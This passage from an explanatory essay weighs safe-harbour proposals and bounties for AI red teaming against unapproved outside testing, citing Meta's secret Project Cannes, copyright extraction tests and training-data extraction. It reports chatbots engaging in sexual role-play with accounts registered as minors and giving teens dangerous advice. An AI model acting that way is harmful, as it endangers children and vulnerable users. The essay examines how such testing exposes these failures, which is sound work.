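For other kinds of testing, researchers have asked developers to offer a safe harbour. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues made the best-known proposal in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They wanted developers to commit not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for reporting flaws (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work (a technical one).

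The technical commitment is harder to keep, because a developer's monitoring software can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal who sends the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies, such as universities, could help decide who qualifies, and that suspended researchers should have a proper way to appeal. If developers made these decisions alone, they could favour researchers who were unlikely to embarrass them.

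Bounties such as Anthropic's already give the testers they accept some protection by authorising them to attack a model. In January 2026 HackerOne, which ran Anthropic's first bounty, published standard wording for a wider promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it.

These promises bind only the organisations that make them. If the shop adopted HackerOne's wording, its testers would still need permission to attack the developer's model. A promise limited to a bounty also protects only the work that the bounty's rules allow. A tester accepted to look for biology jailbreaks could not assume they also had permission to extract novels from the model.

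Project Cannes would be a poor fit for most safe harbours because Meta kept the tests secret from the developers, so it could not have reported flaws to them in the usual way. The Times's position is harder to judge because the newspaper published its examples in a lawsuit, which exposed the problem but also served its claim for damages.

### The case for unapproved testing

A developer that can forbid outside tests can prevent people from finding out about failures. Even the testers it invites may need its approval to publish, as OpenAI's do. Someone who tests a released product independently can look at subjects the developer would rather avoid, such as copyright. Google's bounties don't seem to cover copyright, so an author who wants to know whether Gemini memorised a novel may have to pay for the test.

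Unapproved tests can also lead to fixes. The Wall Street Journal tested Meta's chatbots and found that they would engage in sexual role-play with users registered as minors. Meta called the newspaper's use of them "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Yet it later blocked sexual role-play for minors' accounts, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Chatbots Can Have Sexual Conversations With Underage Users*. Meta objected, as OpenAI did about the Times, that the testers had behaved unlike ordinary users, but a safeguard for children has to work even in conversations that few children have.

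Others have published studies of the same dangers that Project Cannes examined. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* covers one. Parents and regulators can use a published study to question a developer, which they couldn't do with results that stayed in Meta's spreadsheets.

### The case against it

The most serious objection to Project Cannes is that any dangerous answers would have stayed secret. If a contractor found in August 2025 that a rival's chatbot was giving harmful advice to children, the test could not help the developer fix the flaw, because Meta never told the developer about it. The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT in 2023 were also uninvited, but they told OpenAI about the flaw months before they published.

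Large secret tests can interfere with a developer's own safety work. Thousands of invented pleas for help from children could mislead staff measuring how many real users need help, or take up the time of people who review alarming conversations. Developers also have good reason to ban attacks in general, because criminals would claim to be testers if that were enough to escape the ban.

Testers who work without the developer's permission can still have a stake in the results. Meta competes with the companies it tested, and the Times wanted evidence for a lawsuit. Payment can bias unapproved work as easily as work commissioned by a developer. OpenAI says that lawyers suing it did not disclose that they had funded one of the main studies they cited. The court granted OpenAI's motion to strike the study in October 2026, and the plaintiffs withdrew it.

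An unapproved test is easier to defend if the people behind it disclose who paid, use no more fake accounts or personal data than necessary, and report serious flaws to the developer promptly. They should also publish the number of attempts and the grading rule, so others can tell a common failure from a rare one. Meta could have compared the three chatbots and still sent each developer its chatbot's most dangerous answers. It would have lost some secrecy, but its rivals could have started fixing the flaws.
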